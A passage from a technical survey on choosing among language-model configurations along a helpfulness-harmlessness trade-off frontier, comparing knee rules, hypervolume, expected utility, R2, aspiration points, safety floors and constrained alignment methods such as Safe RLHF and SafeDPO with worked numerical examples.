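One alternative measures the bend at each point. It takes the angle, on the outer side of the frontier, between the lines from the point to its two neighbors. At a sharp corner this angle is well above 180 degrees, making it a reflex angle, and the point with the largest reflex angle is the knee. On the rescaled plot, the frontier turns by 24 degrees at b and by 20 at c, so b is the knee. Li and colleagues observe that this angle uses only local information, a problem that Deb and Gupta proposed a "bend angle" to fix in 2011. If the lines run to the two ends of the frontier instead of to the neighbors, b is still the knee, but only by 43.6 degrees to 43.4.

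Branke and colleagues also defined the knee by what users would lose without it. Let λ be a user's weight on helpfulness, so that the value of a configuration to that user is

U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × harmlessness

If a configuration is a user's best option, removing it leaves that user with the second best, a loss equal to the difference in U between the two. Removing any other configuration causes that user no loss. A configuration's expected marginal utility is this loss averaged over all values of λ, and the knee is the configuration with the highest expected marginal utility.

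Among configurations a to e, this rule selects a. Users who care almost entirely about helpfulness lose up to 0.10 if a is removed, because b is their only reasonable fallback. A configuration in the middle has a close substitute on both sides. The rule therefore measures how hard a configuration is to replace, which can be high at the ends even if the frontier has no bend there. Li and colleagues describe a later revision that distinguishes interior points from edge points. A simpler version counts the weightings for which each configuration is best, and b has the largest share at 24%, compared with 18% for c.

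Other definitions are based on trades between configurations. Like Chiu and colleagues, Li and colleagues add up the gains and losses from a trade, each as a share of its range. But Li and colleagues compare each point only with its neighbors, and a point is a knee if it beats all of them. Only configuration c meets this definition. Li and colleagues also describe a ratio from Rachmawati and Srinivasan, which divides the total gain from switching to a point by the total loss. A point's score is its lowest ratio against any alternative. Configuration c scores 1.25, so switching to it from any other configuration gains at least 1.25 rescaled units for each unit lost. Every other configuration scores below 1.

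| Configuration | Distance (x + y − 1) | Bend at the point | Average loss if removed | Lowest gain per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 15° | 0.0111 | 0.27 |
| b | 0.34 | 24° | 0.0057 | 0.80 |
| c | 0.40 | 20° | 0.0029 | 1.25 |
| d | 0.28 | 17° | 0.0027 | 0.60 |
| e | 0 | 14° | 0.0066 | 0.25 |

For the bends at a and e, which have only one neighbor, the missing line is vertical or horizontal.

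On a smooth frontier, the knee can also be defined by sensitivity to the weights on the objectives. As weight shifts gradually from one objective to another, the best point moves along the frontier, quickly where the frontier is nearly straight and slowly around a sharp corner. The knee is the point where the largest resulting change in any objective is smallest. Finding it requires derivatives, so this definition suits a mathematical model of a bridge or an engine better than a list of five trained language models.

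The definitions that select b do so partly because its neighbors are far away. This is also why b makes the largest exclusive contribution to hypervolume, 0.0595 against c's 0.046. If the developer trains one more model at (0.90, 0.40), between a and b, then b's contribution falls to 0.0255, c's becomes the largest, and the bend at b shrinks from 24 degrees to 21. Yet b and c haven't moved, and their distances from the line stay the same. Heidari and colleagues use hypervolume in a way that avoids this problem. They define the knee as the point whose own rectangle, measured from the nadir point, is largest. Among a to e, that point is c.

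### Frontiers with no knee, or several

A straight frontier has no knee. Every point lies on the line between the two ends, so all points tie, as Chiu and colleagues show. On a nearly straight frontier, the rule selects a point, but its margin over the others is so small that the choice means little.

If the frontier sags inward, every point between the ends is on the worse side of the line joining them. The distance rule then selects both ends as a tie, so for a chatbot it would give no way to decide between the most permissive model and the most cautious one. On a test problem with a frontier of this shape, Heidari and colleagues' distance method returned one of the ends, while their largest-rectangle method returned a point near the middle.

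A bumpy frontier can have several knees. Suppose two configurations have rescaled scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), with a dent between them. Both are sharp corners 0.4 beyond the line, but they would suit very different companies. Li and colleagues say that frontiers with more than one knee are not uncommon. Their neighbor-by-neighbor method can find all the knees, but someone still has to choose among them. In tests on 134 problems, the method did about as well as five other methods when there was a single knee, and its advantage grew with the number of knees.

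Li and colleagues also call it "controversial" to compute a knee for only two objectives, because a person can simply look at the plot.

### More than two objectives

With three or more objectives, the plot is hard to read, so a formula would be more useful, but several of the formulas stop working. The bend at a point depends on its two neighbors, and on a surface it is unclear which points those are. Li and colleagues report that expected marginal utility gets worse at telling points apart as objectives are added. Heidari and colleagues could use only their rectangle method on their three-objective test, because their distance method needs a line between two ends.

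Covering the whole frontier also takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives. Jiang and colleagues calculate that ten objectives require 220 points, even with only three divisions per objective. They therefore search directly for one solution close to an ideal point, and report that this outperformed leading methods on a wide range of problems. The search direction still fixes a trade-off in advance, without any input from users.

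Chiu and colleagues' rule works with any number of objectives, but it weights them all equally. They give the example of a move that loses 20% on one objective and gains 15% on each of two others. The net gain is 10%, so a developer following the rule would make the move. If the objectives were harmlessness, humor and brevity, the developer could give up a fifth of the harmlessness range for funnier and shorter responses.

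Counting the same quality twice has a similar effect. Suppose the developer of models a to e scores harmlessness with two reward models that always agree and treats the two scores as separate objectives. The sum of the rescaled scores is then 2.13 for c and 2.19 for d, so d becomes the choice, even though the models haven't changed and the developer has learned nothing new about them.

### Selection rules compared on real systems

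*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of rule matters. Its recommendation experiment used one algorithm with 48 settings on two datasets, Goodreads (books) and Amazon Music. One objective was recall, the share of each user's held-out items that the system recommended. The other was the share of recommendations from the "long tail" of less popular items. Recommending popular items usually raises recall and lowers the long-tail share.

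Paparella and colleagues compared six rules. One takes the equal-weight mean of the rescaled objectives, which is Chiu and colleagues' rule under another name. Another picks the largest single rectangle, and a third picks the point with the shortest straight-line distance to the ideal point. Their own method, Population Distance from Utopia, measures that distance for each user separately and adds up the squared distances. A "calibrated" version gives each user a personal long-tail target based on their past choices. The utility-based knee picks the setting that is best under the largest number of randomly drawn weightings. They also describe the reflex-angle rule but leave it out of their results tables.

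| Rule | Goodreads: recall, long-tail share | Amazon Music: recall, long-tail share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 3.8%, 4.9% | 8.5%, 13.1% |
| Largest rectangle | 4.3%, 4.4% | 6.8%, 19.0% |
| Closest to the ideal point | 5.0%, 3.6% | 8.5%, 13.1% |
| Distance user by user | 4.3%, 4.4% | 6.3%, 19.8% |
| Distance with personal targets | 8.2%, 1.1% | 6.3%, 19.8% |
| Utility-based knee | 8.3%, 1.0% | 9.6%, 7.7% |

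The six rules selected five different settings on Goodreads and four on Amazon Music. On Goodreads, the highest recall among the selected settings was more than double the lowest. Part of the reason is that these frontiers are nearly straight, so small differences between the rules lead to very different choices. The equal-weight scores imply that the farthest point on the frontier is only about 0.08 beyond the line on Goodreads and about 0.16 on Amazon Music, on the scale where c scored 0.40.

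The utility-based knee was close to the high-recall end on both datasets, as was the knee that the same kind of rule chose on a to e. On Goodreads, the setting closest to the ideal point wasn't the best one for any of the random weightings. In a separate search-engine experiment, four models on the frontier were best for 107, 103, 102 and 98 weightings, so another random draw of weightings could easily have changed the winner.

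That search experiment compared ranking quality with speed. The largest-rectangle rule selected a fast model with a quality score of 0.518. The distance rules and the equal-weight mean selected one that scored 0.523 but took about eight times as long per document. Paparella and colleagues hadn't rescaled the objectives here, and the times were only millionths of a second, so speed had almost no effect on the distances. They report that their own method makes the same choice after rescaling, and they consider the slower model better because they think the extra quality is worth the time. That judgment depends on how much extra time a gain in quality is worth, and a search company with a large electricity bill might prefer the faster model.

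In this experiment, only the personal targets use information about what individual users want. Goodreads users had fairly mainstream tastes, with an average long-tail target of 0.65 compared with 0.83 for Amazon Music users. Adding the targets moved the Goodreads choice from the middle of the frontier almost to the high-recall end, but made no difference on Amazon Music. Paparella and colleagues didn't ask users to rate the selected systems, so we can't tell from the experiment which rule selected the best one.

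*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025) tests knee selection on an engineering problem where results can be checked against a correct answer. The task is to estimate a structure's probability of failure using as few computationally demanding simulations as possible. Each choice of simulation trades off testing near the predicted boundary of failure against testing where the prediction is most uncertain. Choosing the knee by the distance rule was generally effective but did poorly in some cases. Adaptive rules that favor uncertain regions early on and shift toward the boundary as the estimate settles met every accuracy target. The best trade-off depended on how far the work had progressed, which can't be determined from the shape of the frontier alone.

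### When the knee is good advice

The position of the knee depends on which models a developer can build. Choosing it is good advice only for users whose exchange rates fall within the range where the knee is the best option. Here the knee is c, and that range is 0.85 to 1.77 units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness. For a user with k = 10, the best choice is e, with a total of 9.65 against 8.18 for c. Giving that user c would be as bad as giving them e with 0.147 less harmlessness.

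Some knees are the best choice over a much wider range of rates than c is. For Qwen, among the three models from Al Hasan and Biswas's study discussed earlier, the highest rate in the range is about 3,000 times the lowest, compared with only about twice for c. The distance rule selects both, even though Qwen is right for almost any plausible user and c is wrong for anyone whose values differ moderately from the rate built into the rule.

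With more configurations, each is best for a narrower interval of exchange rates. If the developer trained fifty models along a smooth curve from a to e, the distance rule would select the model where the exchange rate is closest to the ratio of the two ranges, which is 1.07 here. So on a smooth frontier, following the rule amounts to accepting that rate.

This weighting treats the gain from the least to the most harmless model on the plot as exactly as valuable as the gain from the least to the most helpful. There is little reason to think users share it, since the ends of the plot may only reflect how far the developer pushed the training. For a company that makes homework helpers for children, the gain in harmlessness is probably worth far more than the gain in helpfulness.

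The knee is more useful when the developer also reports the range of weights for which it is the best choice. It is easier to ask a company whether a unit of harmlessness is worth between 0.85 and 1.77 units of helpfulness than to ask for an exact weight. If the company says yes, c is the right choice among the five. If it says a unit of harmlessness is worth more than that, the developer should look at d and e.

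## Choosing and scoring by stated preferences

Hypervolume and the knee don't require anyone to state their preferences. Many researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems on several rewards at once, start from those preferences instead. They hold that how good a model is depends on whom it serves and what that person values. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) call this the utility-based approach in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. It represents each person by a utility function, which turns a model's scores into one number for how well the model serves that person.

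Hayes and colleagues object to the way engineers usually settle trade-offs. An engineer writes a reward formula, trains a system, looks at its behavior, adjusts the formula and repeats until the result seems acceptable. This covers only a few of the possible trade-offs, so the engineer may never see a much better one. The engineer also guesses the preferences of the people who ought to decide, such as a government balancing irrigation against flood risk. Hayes and colleagues propose that developers first collect what they know about users' preferences, then work out which models those users could want, train those models, and help each user choose one.

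*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining company that can dig as usual or send most of its workers exploring. Exploring might pay off hugely, but it might also leave the company unable to fulfill its contracts. The company knows the fine for breaking a contract but not how much doing so would harm its reputation. Vamplew and colleagues would train one plan for each of several estimates of that harm, then let the managers who will use the system compare the plans and choose one.

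### Weights, shortfalls and aspirations

The simplest utility function is the weighted sum, with a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness. At w = 0.6, b scores highest of the five configurations, with 0.73 against 0.71 for c. With this function, a high score on one objective can always make up for a low score on the other.

The Tchebycheff formula describes someone who judges a model by its worst disappointment. It starts from the ideal point, (0.95, 0.95) for a to e, and takes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

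loss = max( w × (0.95 − helpfulness), (1 − w) × (0.95 − harmlessness) )

The model with the smallest loss wins. At equal weights, c has a loss of 0.135, b has 0.20 and d has 0.25.

The engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki replaced the ideal point with an aspiration point, the scores that a decision maker says they want. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (1979), he concluded that any point can be used instead of weights, whether or not an available option can reach it. In *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (1979), he justified the change on the grounds that decision makers tend to think in terms of goals rather than utilities.

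An achievement function scores each option against the aspiration point. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, write it as

U = (1 − ρ) × min_j w_j(g_j − r_j) + ρ × Σ_j w_j(g_j − r_j)

where g_j is the option's score on objective j, r_j is the aspiration, w_j is the weight and ρ is a number close to zero. The first part looks only at the objective that does worst against its aspiration. The second part breaks ties. If a copy of c had a harmlessness of 0.72 instead of 0.75, both would be 0.22 short of a helpfulness aspiration of 0.90, and the first part couldn't tell them apart.

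With equal weights and a tiny ρ, the rule selects the configuration whose smaller difference from the aspiration is largest.

| Configuration | Smaller difference from (0.90, 0.90) | Smaller difference from (0.95, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| b | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| d | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| e | −0.75 | −0.80 |

A team that asks for 0.90 on both objectives gets c, and one that asks for 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.70 on harmlessness gets b.

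In this formula, aspirations mostly express relative priorities rather than absolute standards. Barbati and Greco point out that many aspiration points produce the same ranking. With equal weights, the ranking depends only on the gap between the two aspirations, so a team that asks for only 0.50 on both also gets c. The rule selects c whenever the helpfulness aspiration is between 0.30 below and 0.13 above the harmlessness aspiration. It selects a configuration even if all of them miss both targets, so a team that means 0.90 as a minimum needs a different rule.

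The achievement function keeps rising as scores exceed the aspiration. Vamplew and colleagues describe a utility function for a single reward, −|ω − total reward|, that falls once the total passes the target ω. Their reason is an argument by some AI safety researchers that maximizing a flawed reward can cause harmful side effects. A robot that gathers resources under this function would stop when it had enough and leave the rest for others.

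### Dents in the frontier

A weighted sum never selects a configuration in a dent, such as the earlier example at (0.74, 0.64), which we can call f. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a frontier curves inward along its whole length, a weighted sum selects only the two ends. The paper also cites a theorem that the Tchebycheff formula can reach every point on the frontier with suitable weights. Aspirations can reach f too. Against an aspiration of (0.85, 0.75), f is 0.11 short on both objectives, while c is 0.17 short on helpfulness and b is 0.20 short on harmlessness.

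Training with the Tchebycheff formula is harder because the formula takes a maximum, which has sharp corners where its slope isn't defined. Chen and colleagues quote a guarantee for such functions which implies that halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, apply the same criticism to language models. They replace the weighted sum with a line from the ideal point toward a compromise set by the user's weights. Along this line, the shortfalls on the two objectives keep a fixed ratio. For points a to e, a weight of 80% on helpfulness gives a line on which the helpfulness shortfall is 0.27 times the harmlessness shortfall. The line passes close to b, where the ratio is 0.25. *ParetoHqD* trains a separate model for each line on the example responses nearest to it, and it outperformed five other methods on two alignment tasks. Gu and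 colleagues say only that frontiers may bend inward in alignment, so the gain may owe as much to better selection of training data as to the method's ability to reach points where the frontier bends inward.

One good defense of the weighted sum is that a developer can fill a dent by randomizing. If b handles 36% of conversations and c handles the rest, the average scores are 0.741 and 0.678, which dominate f. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, conclude that weighted sums are enough when such mixtures are acceptable and users care about averages.

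Averages aren't enough when each outcome matters by itself. Felten and colleagues contrast investing, where gains and losses average out, with cancer detection, where every case counts. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to doctors who picked their medicines at random. Suppose a clinic's chatbot needs a harmlessness of at least 0.60 in every conversation, and each configuration always performs at its average. Configuration f always qualifies, but the mixture fails in the 36% of conversations that b handles. The clinic needs the average of the utilities, but the argument for mixing uses the utility of the averages. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for other utility functions.

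### Expected utility and R2

The same view of users gives a way to score a whole family of models. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, start from the fact that developers often don't know the user's utility function during training. Hayes and colleagues credit them with the expected utility metric, defined as

EUM(S) = E_u[ max u(p) over p in S ]

where S is the set of operating points and u is a utility function drawn from an assumed distribution of users, called the prior. Each imagined user picks their favorite model, and the metric is their average utility.

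For a to e, suppose that every user has a weighted-sum utility and that the weights are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

| Configuration | Weight on helpfulness at which it is best | Share of users | Their average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.78 to 1 | 22% | 0.867 |
| b | 0.54 to 0.78 | 24% | 0.748 |
| c | 0.36 to 0.54 | 18% | 0.718 |
| d | 0.19 to 0.36 | 17% | 0.762 |
| e | 0 to 0.19 | 19% | 0.874 |

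The average over all users is about 0.795. The knee, c, is the best configuration for fewer than one user in five. Those users are the least satisfied with their favorite because they want both qualities and no configuration is excellent at both.

Hayes and colleagues prefer expected utility to hypervolume, which doesn't measure anything a user would recognize as a benefit. Adding f to the five configurations raises the hypervolume by 0.0054 but leaves the expected utility unchanged, because no user with a weighted-sum utility would pick f. In Hayes and colleagues' simulated reservoir example, one round of training nearly doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%. The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on where each scale's zero is set.

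R2, an older score from engineering, applies the same idea to Tchebycheff users. It averages each user's smallest loss, so lower is better. For a to e, the average is 0.100. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator*, observe that the ideal point used by R2 is often easier to find than the corner that hypervolume needs. In machine learning, researchers often know the best possible value of an objective but not the worst.

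Researchers usually estimate R2 from a finite list of weights, and the estimate can be very inaccurate if the list is short. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, only e, c and a affect the estimate, which is 0.045, less than half the true value. Schäpermeier and Kerschke found that about 1,000 weights were enough on one test problem. For two objectives, they also derived an exact method, which sorts the points and adds up each one's contribution over the range of weights where it is best. They proved that this exact version always improves when a set gains a useful point, so it is strictly Pareto compliant, as hypervolume is.

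*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) defines a general family of such scores. Each score finds the best result for each preference, then averages those results over a distribution of preferences. Hypervolume belongs to this family and assumes a particular distribution.

### The choice of prior

The main objection to expected utility is that someone has to choose the prior, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose one developer offers a and e, and another offers only c. With evenly spread weights, the pair wins by 0.756 to 0.715. If the weights are spread only between 0.25 and 0.75, which leaves out users who want an extreme, the pair drops to 0.660 while c stays at 0.715, so c wins.

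The shares also depend on the form of the utility function. If the weights stay evenly spread but users follow the Tchebycheff formula, c's share rises from 18% to 31%, the largest of the five, and e's falls from 19% to 8%. Even f would be the favorite of about 12% of these users if a developer offered it. The knee's popularity therefore depends on whether users let one quality make up for another.

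Few researchers defend the even spread as a description of real people's preferences. Tu and colleagues say that the designers of R2 used it "mostly out of convenience", and that no scoring function or distribution is right for everyone. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the expected utility metric as a tool for researchers who have a good prior, for example from knowledge of the application. A company that knows its customers may have such a prior, but a laboratory that publishes a training method usually doesn't.

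Hypervolume and the knee rest on assumptions about users that are as strong as those in an explicit prior, but unstated. A reader who disagrees with an explicit prior can at least change it and redo the calculation. But Rodriguez-Soto (2026) notes that most methods in this field also assume that a utility function exists, and a person who has never weighed helpfulness against harmlessness may not have one.

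### Asking people

Developers can replace some of the guesswork about weights and aspirations by asking people for their preferences. Barbati and Greco warn that supplying exact weights and aspirations may be a significant burden, so their method uses only people's comparisons between pairs of options. An optimization program then searches for weights and aspirations that score the preferred option in each pair at least as high as the other. It keeps each aspiration between the lowest and highest values of that objective. If no weights and aspirations fit all the comparisons, the program adds corrections to the options' scores, keeping the total correction as small as possible. This approach is called ordinal regression because it uses only the order of the options.

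A developer can find the best of five configurations for a weighted-sum user with at most three questions. The first asks whether the user prefers b or c. A user who prefers b then compares it with a. A user who prefers c compares it with d and, if d wins, compares d with e. The winner of the last comparison is the best of the five. No single weight fits a user who prefers both a to b and d to c, since the first preference requires a weight above 0.78 and the second a weight below 0.36. Either the weighted sum describes that user poorly or one of the answers was careless.

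Barbati and Greco demonstrate their method on a knapsack problem, which involves choosing a limited set of items. The method produces one representative answer. Many aspiration points give the same ranking, so the person's comparisons can't identify the one they had in mind. Robust ordinal regression, an earlier approach that Barbati and Greco review, keeps every set of parameters that fits the comparisons. This better reflects the uncertainty after two or three comparisons, when a wide range of weights may still fit.

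Interactive methods don't need a fixed utility function. *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization* (Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays, 1980) describes a system in which the user suggests an aspiration point, the computer finds the nearest point on the frontier, and the user looks at it and suggests another. A product manager might ask for (0.90, 0.90), receive c, read some of its responses and find them too cautious. If the manager then asked for (0.95, 0.70), the system would return b. The manager learns what is possible along the way, and may end up with a preference they didn't have at the start.

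These methods work best when one person or company decides. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users can't interview each of them, but could put the three comparisons to a sample of users and use their answers as the prior. The developer would still have to decide how to treat users whose preferences are rare.

### The average user and the worst-served user

A high average can hide users whom a family of models serves badly. Zintgraf and colleagues' second metric, maximal utility loss, looks for the user who loses most from having a limited choice:

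MUL(S) = max_u [ max u(p) over all available points − max u(p) over S ]

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) reports it alongside expected utility when comparing algorithms. A third option is to use the lowest utility any user receives, without comparing it to what that user could have received.

These three criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose a company can run only two of the five configurations, and its users' weights are evenly spread.

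| Pair | Average utility | Lowest utility | Largest loss compared with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 0.771 | 0.632 | 0.091 |
| b and c | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.200 |
| b and d | 0.775 | 0.686 | 0.100 |

Of the ten possible pairs, {b, d} has the best average, {b, c} has the highest minimum, and {a, d} has the smallest maximum loss.

The lowest utility is a questionable guide here. With b and c on offer, the user at 0.712 puts 54% of the weight on helpfulness and already has the best available model. A user who cares only about harmlessness gets 0.75, when e would have given them 0.95. This loss does not affect the minimum, because 0.75 is still above 0.712. Maximal utility loss accounts for this loss, but calculating it requires knowing the best models that anyone could have offered. Researchers rarely know this, so Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the results of all the methods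 in a comparison.

Guarding the worst-served user doesn't require a full prior, since it doesn't matter how common each preference is, but someone still has to decide which preferences count. If the company ignores users who put less than 10% of the weight on either objective, the largest loss for b and d falls to 0.055. For a and d it stays at 0.091, because the user who loses most from that pair has moderate preferences. Excluding a few extreme users, who may not exist, therefore reverses the ranking of the two pairs.

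### One default or a model that users can steer

Chen and colleagues divide training methods into those that produce a single balanced model, those that produce a few models to choose from, and those that produce a model for any preference on demand. A single model has to serve everyone, and if users have weighted-sum utilities, the model with the highest average utility depends only on their average weight. Among points a to e, it is c whenever the average weight on helpfulness is between 0.36 and 0.54. The average utility of c is about 0.72 whether all users have a weight of 0.45 or half have 0.10 and half have 0.80. Users who agree on 0.45 can't do better than that, but the divided users would average 0.835 if one half could have e and the other half a.

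Offering several models therefore helps more when users disagree more. When users' weights are evenly spread, average utility is 0.715 with c alone, 0.775 with b and d, and 0.795 with all five. Offering b and d thus achieves about three quarters of the gain over c alone that all five achieve.

The gain looks larger when measured by abandoned preferences. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) calls a preference abandoned if a system gives it less than 90% of a baseline's utility. With all five configurations together as the baseline, offering c alone abandons 41% of users, while offering b and d together abandons about 1%.

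Finding the best small selection gets harder as the number of objectives grows. *Exact and Fast Subset Selection Algorithms for the Bi-objective Integral R2 Indicator* (2026) solves the problem exactly for two objectives. For three, *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection* (2026) proves that adding points one at a time, a shortcut also used for hypervolume, achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement over a fixed poor starting value. For points a to e and users with weighted-sum preferences, this shortcut selects c and then a, which gives an average utility of 0.759, compared with 0.775 for the best pair.

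A steerable model can offer many more options, but only if it responds correctly to the user's setting. Its expected utility should therefore use the response each user actually gets, not the best one the model could have given. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages this utility over 101 evenly spaced weights. Lee and colleagues' inner product is the same kind of score. Suppose a model can produce all five operating points but its control works backwards, so a user with weight w gets the configuration meant for 1 − w. Its hypervolume is still 0.6925, but its expected utility is 0.486, below the 0.715 from giving everyone c with no control.

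Bonin and colleagues found a less obvious failure in simulated robots. When a robot misses the requested trade-off, some training methods relabel the attempt as if the user had asked for the trade-off it achieved. This reuses data that would otherwise teach the robot little. But a robot that keeps falling over achieves only a narrow range of trade-offs, so training comes to concentrate on those. Relabeling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and improved them in one. Mixing 25% of the achieved preference with 75% of the requested one restored 16 of the 19 to their original level and cut the share of abandoned preferences from 69% to 6%. Rewards-in-Context also labels language-model responses with the scores they achieved, but it learns differently, from a fixed dataset, so it may not have the same problem.

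Steering also lets each user control harmlessness, which affects other people. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets a, the least harmless configuration, and some users may choose that setting in order to hurt someone. The expected utility metric counts their utility as much as anyone else's. A developer can limit this by capping the weight on helpfulness. With a cap of 0.75, no setting leads to a, and the users who would have chosen it get b instead, losing at most 0.10 in utility each.

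## Setting a safety floor and choosing the most helpful model above it

With a safety floor, the developer sets a minimum harmlessness score, discards every configuration below it, and picks the most helpful one that remains. This prevents a gain in helpfulness from making up for a harmlessness score below the minimum. A weighted sum has no such limit, so a large enough gain in helpfulness makes up for any loss of harmlessness, even if other people suffer that loss.

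With a floor of 0.70, configurations c, d and e qualify, and c is the most helpful. With a floor of 0.85, only d and e qualify, and d is the more helpful. Raising the floor from 0.70 to 0.85 therefore reduces helpfulness by 0.23. With a floor of 0.96, nothing qualifies and the developer has to go back to training. The knee, weighted-sum and aspiration-point methods always select a configuration, however bad the options are.

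### Reasons to treat harm as a limit

Some harms are too rare and too severe to estimate with any confidence. Suppose a company thinks the yearly chance that its chatbot helps someone cause a disaster is somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Even if everyone agrees on how bad the disaster would be, the expected harm varies a thousandfold across that range, and the right weight on harmlessness varies too. The managers may never agree on that weight, but they might well agree that the model must refuse at least 99% of requests for help with weapons.

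Outsiders can also check whether a model meets a safety floor. For example, a regulator can run the model on a set of test prompts and count the refusals. A regulator couldn't test a company's promise to weigh safety properly against usefulness, since most points on a frontier are best for some weighting of the two.

A floor makes it easier to hold people accountable, too. If a company writes its floor down before training, a manager who wants to ship a model below it has to ask for an exception, and somebody has to approve it. With a weighted sum, the same manager can lower the weight on harmlessness a little each time without anyone openly deciding to accept more harm. A floor also requires only ranking harmlessness scores, not putting them on a common scale with helpfulness.

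The main objection to a floor is that it gives harmlessness unlimited value just below the line and none above it. Raising the floor from 0.75 to 0.76 changes the choice from c to d, which lowers helpfulness by 0.23. Few people would accept that trade if someone proposed it to them directly.

Choosing by a floor usually still implies an exchange rate. A company whose floor selects c chooses as if a unit of harmlessness were worth between 0.85 and 1.77 units of helpfulness. For a floor that selects d, the range is 1.77 to 4.29. A configuration in a dent in the frontier, such as f at (0.74, 0.64), is an exception, because a floor of 0.60 selects it but no constant exchange rate would.

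### Training a model to respect a limit

Developers can build the limit into training instead of applying it to finished models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately instead of giving one overall verdict, so they did not have to settle conflicts between the two. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The annotators also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

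From these judgments the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. An ordinary reward model only ranks responses, so it has no natural point at which to draw a line. The cost model's training pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary. The training problem is then to

maximize the average reward, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

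where d is a number the developer chooses. A larger d makes the limit stricter.

To solve it, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as an adjustable penalty on harm. Training alternates between updating the model to maximize reward minus λ times cost and updating λ, which rises when the model is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the model is under it. The developer sets the limit and training adjusts the penalty to meet it, whereas fixed weights require the developer to guess the right penalty in advance. After three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, human evaluators rated the model both more helpful and more harmless. Dai and colleagues also report that the adjustable penalty outperformed fixed weights.

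The final value of λ is the exchange rate between reward and cost that the limit implies. If a small change to the trained model could gain more than λ units of reward per unit of added cost, or remove a unit of cost while losing less than λ units of reward, the update step would make that change. Training settles only where the reward gained or lost per unit of cost equals λ.

The running example gives the same result if the floor applies to average harmlessness and the developer can mix configurations. At a floor of 0.70, the best mixture sends 25% of conversations to b and the rest to c, for a helpfulness of 0.7225. Lowering the floor by 0.01 moves another 5% of conversations from c to b and raises helpfulness by 0.0085. So λ is 0.85, the exchange rate between b and c in the first table. At a floor of 0.85, the best mixture combines c and d, and λ is 1.77. A developer who trains this way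 can read off λ at the end and ask whether the company wants to give up that much helpfulness per unit of harmlessness.

### Limits on averages and limits on every response

Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to every prompt to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. An average lets very safe responses offset dangerous ones, which is the kind of trade the floor was meant to prevent. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, and with d = 0 the model is within the limit.

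*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter goal. It gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and proves that the ideal model then never produces one. In effect λ is infinite, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe response. The method needs no reward or cost model, only pairs of responses with labels for which is more helpful and which are safe. It keeps a pair as it is if the more helpful response is safe. If only the less helpful one is safe, it reverses the preference so that the model learns to prefer the safe response. If neither is safe, it drops the pair. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart without changing the ideal solution.

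Kim and colleagues report much better safety and competitive helpfulness on a standard dataset, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the proof describes an ideal model and assumes the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. A real model trained on about 27,000 labeled pairs can still produce unsafe responses and can only learn to avoid what the labelers recognized as unsafe.

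*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the model to refuse each unsafe training prompt with at least a certain probability and each safe one with at most a certain probability. Within those limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model. Each training prompt has its own exchange rate, λ, which is highest where the limit is hardest to meet.

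A few mislabeled or very hard examples could distort the whole model under such a rule. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the limit on each example loosen by an amount u, with a penalty of βu². The best value of u is λ/(2β), where λ measures how much enforcing the limit hurts performance, so the limits that hurt performance most loosen most. Raising β makes the limits stricter, and a very large β makes them nearly absolute. In tests on three tasks with small language models, the method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. Because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, it can still trade some safety for performance.

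### Refusal as a threshold

For refusals, a developer can work out the best exchange rate from costs. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, n the cost of refusing a harmless prompt, and m the cost of failing to refuse a harmful one. With B and H as the benign and harmful-prompt refusal rates, the expected cost per prompt is

(1 − p) × B × n + p × (1 − H) × m

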